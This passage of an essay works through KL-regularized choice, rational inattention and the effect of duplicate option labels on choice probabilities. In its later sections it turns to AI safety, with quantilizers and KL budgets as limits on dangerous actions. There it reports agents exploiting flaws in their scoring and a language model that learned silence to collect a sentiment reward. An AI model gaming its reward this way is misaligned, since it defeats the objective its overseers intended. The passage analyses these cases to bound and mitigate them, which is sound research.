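| 0 | 85.0% | 75.0% | 70.5% |
| −0.5 | 100% | 87.5% | 74.8% |

A second bus attracts more trips if it is sometimes fast when the first is slow, and this effect fades smoothly as the buses become more alike. In rational inattention, this adjustment follows from what the commuter believes about the buses, whereas in nested logit analysts must estimate such an adjustment from choices.

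The general result covers any two options where each sometimes pays a high amount while the other pays a low amount. If the chooser comes to think the two are more likely to both pay the high amount or both pay the low amount, with each option's own odds unchanged, the total probability of choosing one of them falls. It can stay the same if the chooser was already ignoring all other options. The probability falls because the chooser mostly wants the pair when at least one of them pays the high amount, and this happens less often when they pay alike.

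The bottom row of the second table also shows a drawback. With λ at 0.4, a commuter never takes the train once ρ is below about −0.31, even though at ρ = −0.5 both buses are slow on one morning in eight. The commuter gains more by using their attention to compare the buses with each other than to check whether either is better than the train.

### How this gets around Luce's condition

Under rational inattention, something like Luce's constant ratios holds across states when the menu and beliefs are fixed, but not across menus. Matějka and McKay express this as two axioms about consequences, the goods or outcomes that options lead to, and give an example with three options.

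| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | mug | pen | nothing |
| Option 2 | mug | pen | pen |
| Option 3 | nothing | T-shirt | T-shirt |

Under the first axiom, if neither of two options changes its consequence between two states, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same. Option 2 gives a pen and option 3 a T-shirt in both states 2 and 3, so the change in option 1 must not affect how often people choose option 2 relative to option 3. The second axiom applies to options that give the same thing as each other. Options 1 and 2 both give a mug in state 1 and a pen in state 2, so the ratio of their probabilities must be the same in both states. That ratio need not be 1:1, because people may have had reason to favour one option before learning anything about the state.

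Luce's own condition is stronger and would require people to choose options 1 and 2 equally often in state 2, because both give a pen. If there are at least three options that people sometimes choose, the two weaker axioms hold exactly when the choice probabilities have the form p(a)·exp(U)/Z for some weights p and some payoff for each consequence. An experimenter can therefore test the formula without knowing anyone's payoffs or beliefs. Neither axiom covers painting a bus, because that changes the menu and therefore p.

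### Which labels are duplicates?

All this depends on the chooser knowing beforehand which two labels lead to the same payoff. Suppose a visitor finds three lines on a map, two of which are the same service under different names. The visitor knows that there is a duplicate, but not which two lines are the same. Their beliefs then treat all three labels alike, so by the result on exchangeable options they choose exactly as a softmax chooser would. If all three lines happen to be equally fast today, the duplicated service gets two thirds of the visitor's trips.

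The visitor could use attention to find out which lines are the same. In the theory, this is one more fact about the state that may or may not be worth learning. But under these beliefs the optimal strategy is still softmax, so nothing the visitor learns removes the count effect. Matějka and McKay describe exchangeable beliefs as a plausible benchmark for someone with no specific knowledge of the options, and the red-bus/blue-bus problem applies to that person.

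Uncertainty about how likely the states are is less of a problem. *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention* (Melo, 2026) studies a chooser who doesn't fully trust their prior beliefs and guards against the worst distribution within some distance of them. The choice probabilities keep the same form, with p now reflecting the worst-case beliefs. Duplicates remain harmless in this model because if two buses have the same payoff in every state the chooser considers possible, changing the odds of those states cannot make the buses differ.

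A tiny known difference between near-duplicates has a large effect. If the blue bus always costs a cent more than the red one and is otherwise identical, it is worse in every state, so the chooser never takes it. Softmax would give it almost half the bus trips. Real passengers probably board whichever bus comes first, but then the buses differ in arrival time, which the description left out.

### A prior that moves

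Unlike a fixed prior, a derived prior responds to λ and the payoffs, and to beliefs about states that may not occur. Matějka and McKay's supplementary material (2014) solves the case of one uncertain and one certain option. If the train pays 1/2 and f is the probability that the bus is fast, their formula simplifies to

p(bus) = (f·(x + 1) − 1)/(x − 1), where x = exp(1/(2λ))

If the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, the commuter doesn't look and always takes the option that initially seemed better. The next table keeps λ at 0.4 and varies only the belief.

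| Belief that the bus is fast | Average share of bus trips | Chance of taking a bus that is fast today |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 78% |
| 40% | 32% | 62% |
| 25% | 5% | 15% |
| under 22% | 0% | 0% |

Today's payoffs are the same in every row of the last column, with a fast bus at the stop and the train unchanged. Yet the probability of boarding the bus ranges from 78% to zero, depending on what the commuter believed beforehand. Predicting this behaviour therefore requires knowing the beliefs as well as the payoffs.

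The cost of information, λ, has a similar effect. A commuter who thinks the bus is fast 40% of the time takes it on 40% of trips when λ is near zero, 32% when λ = 0.4 and 9% when λ = 1. When λ is above about 1.23, they never take it. Under a fixed prior, by contrast, every option with positive prior weight always has some chance of being chosen.

With the derived prior, an option's average probability never falls when its payoff rises in some states and falls in none. This can fail for people who cannot choose what to learn. Matějka and McKay describe a chooser facing two equally likely states. The first option pays −2 in one state and 4 in the other, while the second pays 0 and −2. The only signal is a noisy reading of the second option's payoff. As long as that payoff varies, the chooser can learn the state from the reading, and takes each option half the time. Raising the second option's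 −2 to 0 makes its payoff constant, so the chooser learns nothing from the reading and always takes the first option.

### How a new option can revive an old one

Under softmax, and under every random utility model, adding an option can never make an existing option more likely to be chosen, a property economists call regularity. Rational inattention violates regularity because adding an option can raise the probability of an existing one, even from zero.

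A trader with a van can take either of two routes to sell goods in the next town. The ring road has a payoff of 1/2. An illegal short cut through a pedestrian square has a payoff of 1 on ordinary days and 0 on market days, when stalls block the way. Four days in five are market days, and λ is 0.4. Apart from the setting, this is the commuter's problem with a 20% chance of a fast bus. That chance is below the threshold of about 22%, so the trader always takes the ring road and never checks the market calendar.

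Now suppose the town lets the trader sell in the square, which pays 1 on market days and −1 on other days, when there are no customers. This makes it worth knowing what day it is. Solving for the new p gives 79% for selling in the square, 21% for the short cut and zero for the ring road. On ordinary days the van now goes through the pedestrian square 98% of the time, up from zero.

Matějka and McKay prove that this can happen at any positive λ, provided the new option's stakes are high enough to make the state worth investigating. Once the chooser has information about the state, the neglected option only needs to be good in the states where that information favors choosing it, rather than good on average.

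If the short cut endangers pedestrians and the trader's payoffs ignore this, the new permit creates a danger even though it is harmless in itself. The trader had stayed out of the square because checking the calendar wasn't worth the trouble, and the permit made checking worthwhile. So a harmful option that a rationally inattentive chooser never takes from one menu may become common on a larger menu, even if every added option is harmless. A fixed prior with zero weight on the short cut would have kept the van out whatever other options were available. The risk comes from added options that change what is worth knowing. Exact duplicates can't make an unused option come back into use, because they leave every other option's probability unchanged.

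### Other prices for information

*Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2017) replaces mutual information with a wider class of costs and shows that each random utility model with additive errors has a counterpart in that class. With the right cost, for instance, rationally inattentive people produce the choice shares of nested logit. They can still violate regularity, which no random utility model with fixed utilities allows, because the utilities in the matching model include a term that depends on p, and p changes with the menu and with beliefs. The published version (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) accordingly states the equivalence for one given set of prior beliefs. In an example from the 2017 paper, adding a fourth option raises an existing option's average probability from 29% to 51% under mutual information, and from 29% to 57% under the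 nested-logit cost.

If all nests have the same parameter τ, the nested-logit cost works out as

λ·[τ·I(option) + (1 − τ)·I(nest)]

where I(option) is the mutual information between the state and the chosen option, and I(nest) is the same quantity for the nest it belongs to. Telling apart two options in the same nest therefore costs less than telling apart two in different nests. Fosgerau and colleagues compare this to a shopper who learns something about the freshness of all the vegetables by looking at any of them.

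One simulation has five options with independent payoffs from the same distribution, three in one nest and two in the other. Under mutual information, the chooser takes each option 20% of the time on average and finds the best one 28% of the time. With τ at 0.5, the chooser takes each option in the larger nest 22% of the time and each in the smaller one 17%, and finds the best option 35% of the time. The improvement is expected, because the formula's penalty is never larger than mutual information for the same behaviour. The uneven shares come from the grouping, since nothing about the payoffs distinguishes the two nests.

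With this cost, duplicates are harmless only if the modeller puts them in the same nest. Suppose the bus and the train are in separate nests, and someone adds a copy of the bus to the train's nest. The commuter can now compare bus and train within one nest, where the cost parameter is τλ instead of λ. At τ = 0.5, the probability of taking a fast bus rises from 77.7% to 92.4%. Mutual information avoids this because it depends only on what the choice reveals about the state, however the labels are grouped. *Modeling information acquisition* (2025) extends Matějka and McKay's solution to another broad family of cost functions, some of which also lead to behaviour related to nested logit.

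### From menus to a continuum

Many choices, such as how much to spend or how fast to drive, have no natural list of options. Engh extends Matějka and McKay's results to such cases by splitting the problem in two. The inner step fixes p, the overall distribution of the chooser's actions, and finds the best way to match actions to states given the cost of information. This is known as the Schrödinger bridge problem. The outer step finds the best p. At the optimum, shifting weight toward any action brings no gain, and shifting weight among the actions in use brings neither gain nor loss. Shifting weight to a duplicate of an action in use also brings neither gain nor loss, so the chooser has no reason to give the pair more weight than the single action had.

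An optimal strategy exists if the set of actions is compact (a closed interval, for example) and payoffs never jump downward as one approaches an action. The choice probabilities have the same form as before, with integrals in place of sums. Engh concludes that one can validly model a chooser with a continuum of actions as choosing from a finely divided list.

The spacing of the list matters much less under rational inattention than under softmax. If a list has ten speeds between 50 and 60 km/h and only two between 60 and 70, softmax favours the lower range by λ·ln 5, and adding speeds to both ranges in the same proportion preserves the bias. A rationally inattentive driver who knows how payoffs vary with speed can put the weight wherever it helps most. If payoffs change smoothly and the list is fine enough, moving that weight to the nearest listed speed reduces the driver's payoff very little.

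The theory does not determine how to divide the weight among actions that are exact duplicates. In a postscript, Engh mentions a variant that penalizes average behaviour for departing from a given prior over actions, and reports that it is much better behaved. The penalty would determine the split between the red and the blue bus, but it would also make choices depend on the labels again, unless the prior gives the two buses together the weight of one.

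## When does a KL penalty give the same answer for every partition?

A KL penalty gives the same answer for every partition if the prior weight is attached to the actions rather than their labels. Splitting an option then divides its weight among the parts. If the parts have different payoffs, the unsplit option also needs the right single payoff, which is not their average.

### Splitting an option into duplicates

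Take a list of options with prior weights p and payoffs U, and replace one option a with m parts a₁ to aₘ. Suppose that the weights of the parts add up to p(a), that every part has payoff U(a), and that nothing else changes, including λ. Then every option on the old list keeps its probability, counting the parts of a together. The proof takes one line, because the parts together weigh

Σ p(aᵢ)·exp(U(aᵢ)/λ) = exp(U(a)/λ)·Σ p(aᵢ) = p(a)·exp(U(a)/λ)

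which is what a weighed before. The total Z therefore stays the same, and so does every share. The parts divide the probability of a in proportion to their prior weights, which need not be equal.

The habitual walker has a prior of 10% for taxis, 30% for public transport and 60% for walking, and takes a taxi 34% of the time at λ = 1. If the city has two taxi firms with priors of 7% and 3%, the walker uses them 24% and 10% of the time, which still adds up to 34%. The total would be the same for a thousand firms whose priors add up to 10%. An option with zero prior weight stays at zero however finely someone splits it.

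The condition on the weights is also necessary. If the parts together have w times the old weight relative to the other options, the split multiplies the odds of choosing a by w, the same effect as adding λ·ln w to its payoff. When each copy keeps the full weight of the original, w equals m and this bonus is the count effect. For example, if the walker's two taxi firms get 10% each and the prior is then rescaled to sum to one, the share of taxis rises from 34% to 51%.

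### Why softmax fails

Softmax gives each of N labels a prior weight of 1/N. Splitting one option into m duplicates gives N + m − 1 labels, so the split option's total prior weight rises to m/(N + m − 1) and every other option's falls to 1/(N + m − 1). The prior over labels is uniform before and after the split, but the prior over what the person does changes, so the two KL penalties measure distance from different priors. If a softmax chooser instead kept the original prior weight of one third for taxis and gave each of two firms a sixth, they would still take a taxi 67% of the time at λ = 1.

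If each option i is replaced by kᵢ duplicates, a uniform prior over the duplicates gives option i a total weight of kᵢ/Σk. This equals the original 1/N for every option only when all the kᵢ are the same. Yellott's example of trays of drinks led to the same exception, but here it doesn't depend on any assumption about random errors.

An uneven prior can also be read as a uniform one. Gottwald and Braun (2019), in *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty*, treat each prior weight as the size of a group of equally likely elementary options. A prior of 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3 corresponds to six elementary options in groups of one, three and two. (Fractions can approximate irrational weights as closely as one likes.) The walker's prior corresponds to ten labels: one for taxis, three for public transport and six for walking. Plain softmax on those ten labels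 gives 34%, 38% and 28%, exactly the walker's shares. Using a fixed prior is therefore equivalent to counting once, on a list that never changes. This makes behaviour consistent across relabellings, but it doesn't show that the original count was sensible.

### Groups with unequal payoffs

Most groups contain options that are merely similar. To find the payoff that should stand for such a group, let π(G) be the total probability of group G, and let π(a|G) = π(a)/π(G) be the probability of a given that the choice falls in G. Define p(G) and p(a|G) in the same way. Then ln(π(a)/p(a)) is the sum of ln(π(G)/p(G)) and ln(π(a|G)/p(a|G)), and averaging over the options gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

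KL(π‖p) = Σ π(G)·ln(π(G)/p(G)) + Σ π(G)·KL(π(·|G)‖p(·|G))

Both sums run over the groups. The first is the divergence between the groups' shares and their prior weights, and the second is the average divergence inside the groups. With this expression for the divergence, the chooser's objective becomes

Σ π(G)·[Σ π(a|G)·U(a) − λ·KL(π(·|G)‖p(·|G))] − λ·Σ π(G)·ln(π(G)/p(G))

The bracket depends only on what the chooser does inside G, and it is the KL-regularized objective for a menu that consists of G alone. The chooser can therefore maximize each bracket separately. Its highest value is the group's certainty equivalent:

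U(G) = λ·ln Σ p(a|G)·exp(U(a)/λ)

What remains is KL-regularized choice among groups with prior weights p(G) and payoffs U(G), so

π(G) = p(G)·exp(U(G)/λ)/Z

where Z has the same value as on the long list. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive this invariance of Z under the heading of "granularity".

The softmax version of the certainty equivalent adds up the exponentials, whereas this one averages them using the prior. For m duplicates with payoff U, the softmax version is therefore U + λ·ln m and this one is U. For a bus with payoff 1 and a tram with payoff 0.5, the softmax version is 1.47 at λ = 1, and the version with a prior is 0.78 if both have equal prior weight. With the prior, adding the tram lowers the value of public transport from 1 to 0.78, because half of the prior weight moves from the bus to the worse tram.

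The formula also applies when neither list refines the other, as when one planner sorts trips by vehicle and another by departure time. Both lists are coarser than a list of every combination of vehicle and departure time. If both planners use certainty equivalents computed from the same prior on that finer list, they agree on the probability of any set of trips that both can describe.

### Why not use the average?

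Suppose someone can drive, with a payoff of 2, or take public transport, and each has a prior weight of one half. Public transport consists of a slow bus with a payoff of 0 and an express train with a payoff of 5. Out of habit, the person gives the bus 90% of public transport's prior weight, so the group's average payoff under the prior is 0.5. The table compares public transport's true share, computed from all three options, with the shares we would get by using the group's average or best payoff instead.

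| λ | Certainty equivalent | True share | Share using the average | Share using the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 4.42 | 99.99% | 0.2% | 99.999% |
| 1 | 2.76 | 68% | 18% | 95% |
| 4 | 0.89 | 43% | 41% | 68% |
| 100 | 0.51 | 49.6% | 49.6% | 50.7% |

The average is wrong because it is the expected payoff of someone who picks the bus on nine out of ten public transport trips. At λ = 1, the person takes the train on 94% of those trips. The certainty equivalent includes the gain from taking the train more often, minus the KL penalty for doing so. It is always at least as high as the average, and the two are equal only if every member of the group with positive weight has the same payoff.

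A group's certainty equivalent, like a whole menu's, approaches the best payoff as λ falls toward zero and the average payoff as λ grows. For small λ, it is roughly the best payoff minus λ·ln(1/q), where q is the best option's share of the group's prior weight and must be above zero. Here that gives 5 − 2.30λ. For large λ, it exceeds the average by about the variance of the payoffs divided by 2λ, which is 0.011 in the last row of the table.

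The average would be correct at any λ if chance, rather than the person, selected the option within the group. For example, taking public transport might mean going to a stop and boarding whichever came first, the bus or the train.

### Choosing by sampling

Ortega and colleagues also describe a way to sample KL-regularized choices without computing Z. The agent draws an option at random from the prior and accepts it with probability exp((U(a) − U\*)/λ), where U\* is a target at least as high as the best payoff. If it rejects the option, it draws again. The accepted options follow π exactly, because each option is drawn with probability p(a) and accepted with probability proportional to exp(U(a)/λ).

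With a target of 2 and λ = 1, the walker always accepts a taxi, accepts public transport 37% of the time and accepts walking 14% of the time. The walker needs 3.4 draws on average to accept an option. Listing a thousand taxi firms doesn't change these figures as long as the firms share the original 10%, because the chance of drawing a taxi is still the same. In one simulation, Ortega and colleagues gave an agent a million policies with a uniform prior, and they point out that its performance would not depend on the number of policies if the payoffs kept the same distribution.

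In this procedure, the certainty equivalent U(G) is the payoff at which a single option would have the same chance of being accepted as a draw from group G. That chance is the prior-weighted average of the members' acceptance chances, which equals exp((U(G) − U\*)/λ).

Ortega and colleagues conclude that the effort of deciding is the same for every partition of the options, which holds if the target stays the same. In the example with the express train at λ = 1, the target for the full list must be at least 5, and a target of 5 takes 12.8 draws on average. On the short list, the highest payoff is the group's certainty equivalent of 2.76, and a target of 2.76 takes only 1.4 draws on average. But someone must already have evaluated the bus and the train to calculate the 2.76.

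### What merging options does to the penalty

The chain rule's term for divergence inside the groups can't be negative, so the divergence between groups is never larger than the divergence between individual options. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which holds that discarding detail can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. Merging options leaves the divergence unchanged only if the members of each group keep the proportions they had under the prior.

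Suppose a commuter's prior gives the train one half, the red bus a quarter and the blue bus a quarter. The commuter still takes the train half the time but now always picks red when taking a bus. The divergence from the prior is 0.35 over the three labels but zero over "train" and "bus". A penalty on the three labels is therefore 0.35λ, even though the change doesn't affect how or when the commuter gets to work.

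A chooser who can adjust every probability avoids this penalty by keeping the prior proportions among duplicates. This gives a second proof of the invariance result. Merging duplicates doesn't change the expected payoff and can't raise the divergence, so no behaviour on the long list can do better than the best behaviour on the short one. Splitting the short list's probabilities among the duplicates in prior proportions achieves the same value on the long list. The argument also covers a chooser who faces a fixed limit on divergence instead of a penalty, because the highest payoff achievable within any limit is the same on both lists.

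In machine learning the charge for inconsequential differences can be harder to avoid. Tirumala, Noh and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL*, train simulated bodies with two levels of control. A high-level controller picks an abstract action z, and a low-level controller turns it into a motor action a. The divergence between the motor actions and their prior is hard to compute, because many values of z can lead to the same movement. The researchers therefore charge for an upper bound:

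KL(a) ≤ KL(z) + average KL(a|z)

By the chain rule, the gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between the agent's and the prior's distributions over abstract actions given each motor action. The agent therefore incurs a penalty for choosing abstract actions in different proportions from the prior, even when its body moves in the same way. An unrestricted agent could reduce this extra penalty to zero, but Tirumala and colleagues withhold task information from the low-level controller so that its skills transfer to new tasks. Under this restriction, some of the extra penalty may remain.

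### Why KL?

The second proof doesn't use the logarithm. It also works for other f-divergences, which are penalties of the form Σ p(a)·f(π(a)/p(a)), when f is strictly convex, because merging options can't increase them either. Many penalties would therefore be suitable if exact duplicates were the only concern.

When the options in a group have unequal payoffs, fewer penalties give the same answer for every partition. With the chi-square penalty, for example, where f(t) = (t − 1)², the best mix of options inside a group depends on how much probability the group receives, so no single payoff can replace the group on every menu. Under a KL penalty, the group's certainty equivalent can replace it, because it depends only on the group's own payoffs and prior proportions, and on λ.

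Ortega and Braun derive the logarithm from three assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a set of possibilities. They assume that the cost depends only on the conditional probability of the narrower set given the wider one, that it rises as this probability falls, and that the costs of successive steps add up. Only a multiple of −ln(probability) satisfies all three. Their physical model is a single gas molecule in a box held at constant temperature. Pushing the molecule into a fraction q of the volume takes work proportional to −ln q, and drawing extra lines on the wall of the box does not change that work.

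Additivity already requires that choosing a bus and then a red bus cost the same as choosing a red bus directly. So the framework assumes much of what makes the answer independent of the partition, and its main contribution is to show how few other assumptions are needed. Gottwald and Braun prove the corresponding uniqueness result for costs measured relative to a prior. If the cost of a decision always equals the sum of the costs of its stages, it must be proportional to KL divergence.

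They also state that for every f-divergence, the total penalty for making a decision in stages is no larger than the penalty for making it all at once. The chi-square divergence is a counterexample. Take three options with prior weights 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, and final probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9. The penalty for choosing directly is 0.66. Choosing first between the pair and the third option gives a penalty of 0.64, and choosing within the pair adds 0.1 on average, for a total of 0.74. KL's uniqueness as an additive penalty doesn't depend on this claim, but under other penalties, staging a decision can raise or lower the total.

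### Decisions in stages

The same reasoning applies to decisions that unfold over time. A decision tree has a node for each point at which something gets settled, and each path through the tree is a complete course of action. In Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making*, one solves the last decisions first and works backwards. If the branch x from node s brings an immediate reward R(x) and leads to a node with value V(x), then

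V(s) = λ·ln Σ p(x|s)·exp((R(x) + V(x))/λ)

Each node's value is the certainty equivalent of everything that can still happen after it. If λ is the same everywhere, the tree produces the same behaviour as a single choice among all its complete paths. A commuter who chooses the vehicle first and then the departure time therefore behaves the same as one who chooses in the opposite order, provided both trees give every complete path the same prior weight.

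Grouping matters when λ varies within the tree. In the example with the express train, suppose λ is 1 for choosing between driving and public transport, but 0.25 for choosing between the bus and the train. The value of public transport rises from 2.76 to 4.42, and its share rises from 68% to 92%. The nested logit model has the same structure, with a lower temperature inside nests than between them. Cundy and Filan also assume that people carry out a familiar skill, such as driving to a landmark, with fewer lapses than they make in choosing among skills. Adding duplicates to such a tree still doesn't change the other options' probabilities if the duplicates split the original option's prior weight, since the certainty equivalent of equal payoffs is the same at every λ.

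One can change the price at a node without changing behaviour, but then the payoffs have to change too. For a change from λ to λ′, Ortega and Braun show that the new payoffs must be

U′(a) = U(a) − (λ − λ′)·ln(π(a)/p(a))

This multiplies each payoff's distance from the certainty equivalent by λ′/λ. Lowering the penalty weight within public transport from 1 to 0.25 would require changing the train's payoff from 5 to 3.32 and the bus's from 0 to 2.07. Ortega and colleagues call two problems equivalent if they have the same prior, final probabilities and certainty equivalent, and show how to convert any tree into an equivalent one with any other non-zero penalty weights.

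They also allow negative weights on the KL penalty for steps that an opponent controls. As a result, a problem in which a cautious agent faces a hostile environment is equivalent to one in which the agent picks a harmful action, hoping the environment will save it. We therefore can't tell from choice probabilities alone which description is correct.

### What can still break the invariance?

The answer most often changes with the partition because the prior is recomputed from the labels. Anyone who applies plain softmax or an entropy bonus to a new list of actions does this, perhaps without noticing that there is a prior. Rational inattention also recomputes the prior for each menu, but it uses payoffs and beliefs, so adding a duplicate doesn't change the answer. Even with a fixed prior, someone has to recognize that a new label refers to an existing option, or the label may receive its own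 weight.

Averaging payoffs within groups also breaks the invariance, and it can hide a rare but attractive option such as the express train.

Another cause is an agent that can't use the finer options freely. Gottwald and Braun allow for this by letting the agent search only a subset of the possible probability distributions, as when a model has too few adjustable parameters to set every probability separately. Suppose that, whatever the payoffs, the agent must choose among the members of G with fixed probabilities r. The group is then worth

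Σ r(a)·U(a) − λ·KL(r‖p(·|G))

If r equals the prior proportions, this is the average payoff, so averaging is right for an agent that can't tell the bus from the train. If the agent can produce only one of m duplicates with equal prior weights, the group is worth U − λ·ln m, which is the count effect with its sign reversed. For example, if a robot can hail taxis only with its left hand, but its prior splits the weight of taxis equally between its two hands, it behaves as if taxis were worth 0.69λ less than they are. Refining the list can therefore make an action more or less likely, depending on how the agent's abilities match the prior.

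The penalty weight λ may also change with the menu. Ortega and Braun raise this possibility when they discuss Luce's condition, and consider it more important than a change in the prior. A longer list might tire a person out or leave less time per option. Either would raise λ and move all the shares towards the prior, even if the added labels were exact duplicates.

Finally, the options may overlap, so the list isn't a partition. In Cundy and Filan's model of a taxi driver on a small grid, the options include both single moves such as "north" and shortcuts such as "go to this landmark". Several sequences of options can therefore produce the same route, and the route's probability is the sum of theirs. If a route passes m landmarks and shortcuts lead to each of them from n other points on the way, nᵐ sequences produce it. Cundy and Filan want familiar routes to gain probability this way because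 people rely on shortcuts they know. To make the result independent of which shortcuts are listed, one would have to put the prior on complete routes and divide each route's weight among the sequences that produce it.

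## How much can relabelling change the probability of a dangerous action?

Under softmax, relabelling can give a dangerous action almost any probability. Suppose an agent has a safe action with payoff 1 and a dangerous action with payoff 0, and λ is 0.5. The payoffs are the agent's own scores and need not reflect harm to others. If the list has m labels for the dangerous action and n for the safe one, the odds of the dangerous action are (m/n)·exp(−2), so whoever writes the list can make them as high or as low as they like by choosing m and n.

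| Dangerous labels | Safe labels | Danger, softmax | Danger, fixed 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.9% | 0.14% |
| 10 | 1 | 57.5% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 1 | 93.1% | 0.14% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.3% | 0.14% |

The last column stays constant because the labels for each action share a fixed prior weight. Its values are low only because someone chose a 1% prior for the dangerous action. With a 50% prior, the column would still be constant, but at 11.9%.

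### What can a coarse description hide?

Now suppose the dangerous action covers a hundred variants that share the 1% prior equally. Ninety-nine have payoff 0, and one has payoff 5, perhaps because it exploits a flaw in the agent's scoring. Using the group's average payoff of 0.05 would give a 0.15% probability of danger, but the correct probability is 23%.

The exceptional variant has a prior of 0.01%, but its payoff multiplies that by exp(10), or about 22,000, giving it a weight of 2.20. The other variants add 0.01, and the safe action has a weight of 7.32. The group's certainty equivalent is 2.70, far above its average payoff. An analyst who tested ten of the variants at random would miss the exceptional one nine times out of ten, and would then report a 0.14% probability of the dangerous action.

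If the exceptional variant had a payoff of 10 instead of 5, the probability of danger would be 99.98%. So a fixed prior protects against relabelling, but it does not by itself cap the probability of danger.

### Limits that hold for any event

A ceiling on the probability of a dangerous action has to come from a limit on how far the agent can move from its prior. This limit is most useful when it applies to every event, meaning any set of actions, because then it holds however the actions are divided into options. Let D be the set of all dangerous actions and p(D) its total prior weight.

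If all payoffs lie within a range of width R, KL-regularized choice can multiply the prior odds of any event by at most exp(R/λ). With payoffs between 0 and 1 and λ at 0.5, a 1% prior probability of a dangerous action can rise to at most 6.9%. With payoffs between 0 and 5 and the same λ, it can rise to 99.6%, so this limit is useful only when the range is narrow compared with λ.

Quantilizers avoid this dependence on the size of payoffs. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed them as a safer alternative to agents that always take the best action. A quantilizer ranks actions by payoff and samples from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as a record of what people do. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, restates Taylor's main result. Every action above the cutoff gets its base probability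 divided by q, the action at the cutoff gets at most that, and the rest get nothing. Adding up over the dangerous actions gives

π(D) ≤ p(D)/q

With a 1% prior on danger and q = 0.1, the quantilizer takes a dangerous action at most 10% of the time, whatever the payoffs. It would reach 10% only if every dangerous variant outranked the safe action. In the example with one exceptional variant, the quantilizer takes a dangerous action 0.1% of the time, compared with 23% for the KL-regularized chooser. Raising that variant's payoff from 5 to 5 million would not change the quantilizer's probability, since the variant already ranks first.

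The same argument limits expected harm. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times that from the base distribution, which is acceptable if the base is very safe. Carey shows that the guarantee depends on the kind of error in the payoffs. The quantilizer's guarantee is the best available if hidden harm can be arbitrarily large, but if that harm has a known cap, either copying the base or simply maximizing can have a better guarantee.

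Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with misleading rewards, such as a reward for making a hopping robot lean forward. They outperformed ordinary reinforcement learning on the true objective in all three. But compared with imitating the human demonstrations, they did substantially better on the hopping task, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse on the other two.

The factor 1/q applies to whatever the agent samples as a unit. If the agent quantilizes each of six steps separately with q = 0.1, a particular six-step plan can become up to a million times more likely than under the base distribution. Carey therefore treats a whole policy as one action when applying the theory to tasks with many steps.

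### How much can a divergence budget buy?

Another option is to cap the KL divergence from the base distribution. The cap is usually in nats, the units that come from using natural logarithms. Since merging actions can't increase the divergence, the two-option list "D or not D" gives a limit for any dangerous set. If the budget is d and x is the new probability of D, then

x·ln(x/p(D)) + (1 − x)·ln((1 − x)/(1 − p(D))) ≤ d

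An agent can reach this limit exactly by raising the total probability of D while keeping the relative probabilities within D, and those among the actions outside D, unchanged. The table gives the highest probability D can reach.

| Budget | p(D) = 1 in 100 | p(D) = 1 in a million | p(D) = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 nats | 8.1% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| 1 nat | 36% | 9.5% | 5.9% |
| 10 nats | 100% | 76% | 52% |
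| 20 nats | 100% | 100% | 97% |

Making a very rare event more likely uses up the KL budget slowly because KL divergence is an average over the agent's actions. The event's log-probability ratio is large, but it is weighted by the event's new probability, which is still small. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) approximates the KL divergence from raising a rare event's probability from p(D) to a small value x as x·ln(x/p(D)). By this approximation, a budget of 1 nat can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 8.8%, close to the exact 9.5%.

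General-purpose inequalities are much looser for rare events. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) uses two standard ones, which cap the change in any event's probability at √(d/2) and √(1 − exp(−d)). For d = 1 nat, the caps are 71 and 80 percentage points.

With a KL budget of d nats, an agent can make any event certain if its base probability is at least exp(−d). In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to play a teacher, with a budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. They rewarded it when a simulated student's replies had positive sentiment. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. It used much of the budget at the start to switch to silence, and staying silent then used little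 more. With 10 nats it did the same less reliably. Silence was no less frequent in longer conversations with the same total budget, so Cohen and colleagues advise developers to watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token (the unit of text a model produces at each step).

An event with zero base probability stays impossible under any finite KL budget. But a cap of 0.1 on total variation distance, the largest change in any event's probability, would allow the same event to reach 10%.

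But it is hard to get zero probabilities from a base that imitates people. Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator must leave some probability on actions that the people it imitates would never take, because it has not seen enough to rule them out. They doubt that a teacher would keep answering with silence in even one in 22,000 of the conversations people might collect for training, yet 10 nats were enough to move the model most of the way to that behaviour. All these limits depend on the base's p(D), which may be much higher than the probability that a trusted person would do the same thing.

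### When the base counts labels

These limits hold for any partition only if the base distribution stays the same. Suppose a quantilizer with q = 0.1 uses a base that is uniform over labels, and the list has one dangerous label and 99 safe ones. Then p(D) is 1% and the ceiling is 10%. If someone splits the dangerous label into 100, the dangerous labels make up 100 of 199, or 50.3%, and the ceiling rises to 503%, so it no longer restricts the quantilizer.

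The agent might still behave well, depending on how the labels are ranked. The top tenth of the list contains 19.9 labels, so if all the safe labels rank above all the dangerous ones, the agent never takes a dangerous action. If just one dangerous variant ranks above the safe labels, the agent takes a dangerous action 5% of the time. If 20 do, it always takes one. Under the original base, with the 1% shared among the hundred variants, those 20 would together have a weight of 0.2%, and the agent would choose one of them at most 2% of the time.

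Relabelling also weakens a limit on KL divergence. Making a dangerous action certain takes 4.6 nats when its base probability is 1%, but only 0.69 nats once relabelling has raised that probability to 50.3%.

### When are extra labels extra chances?

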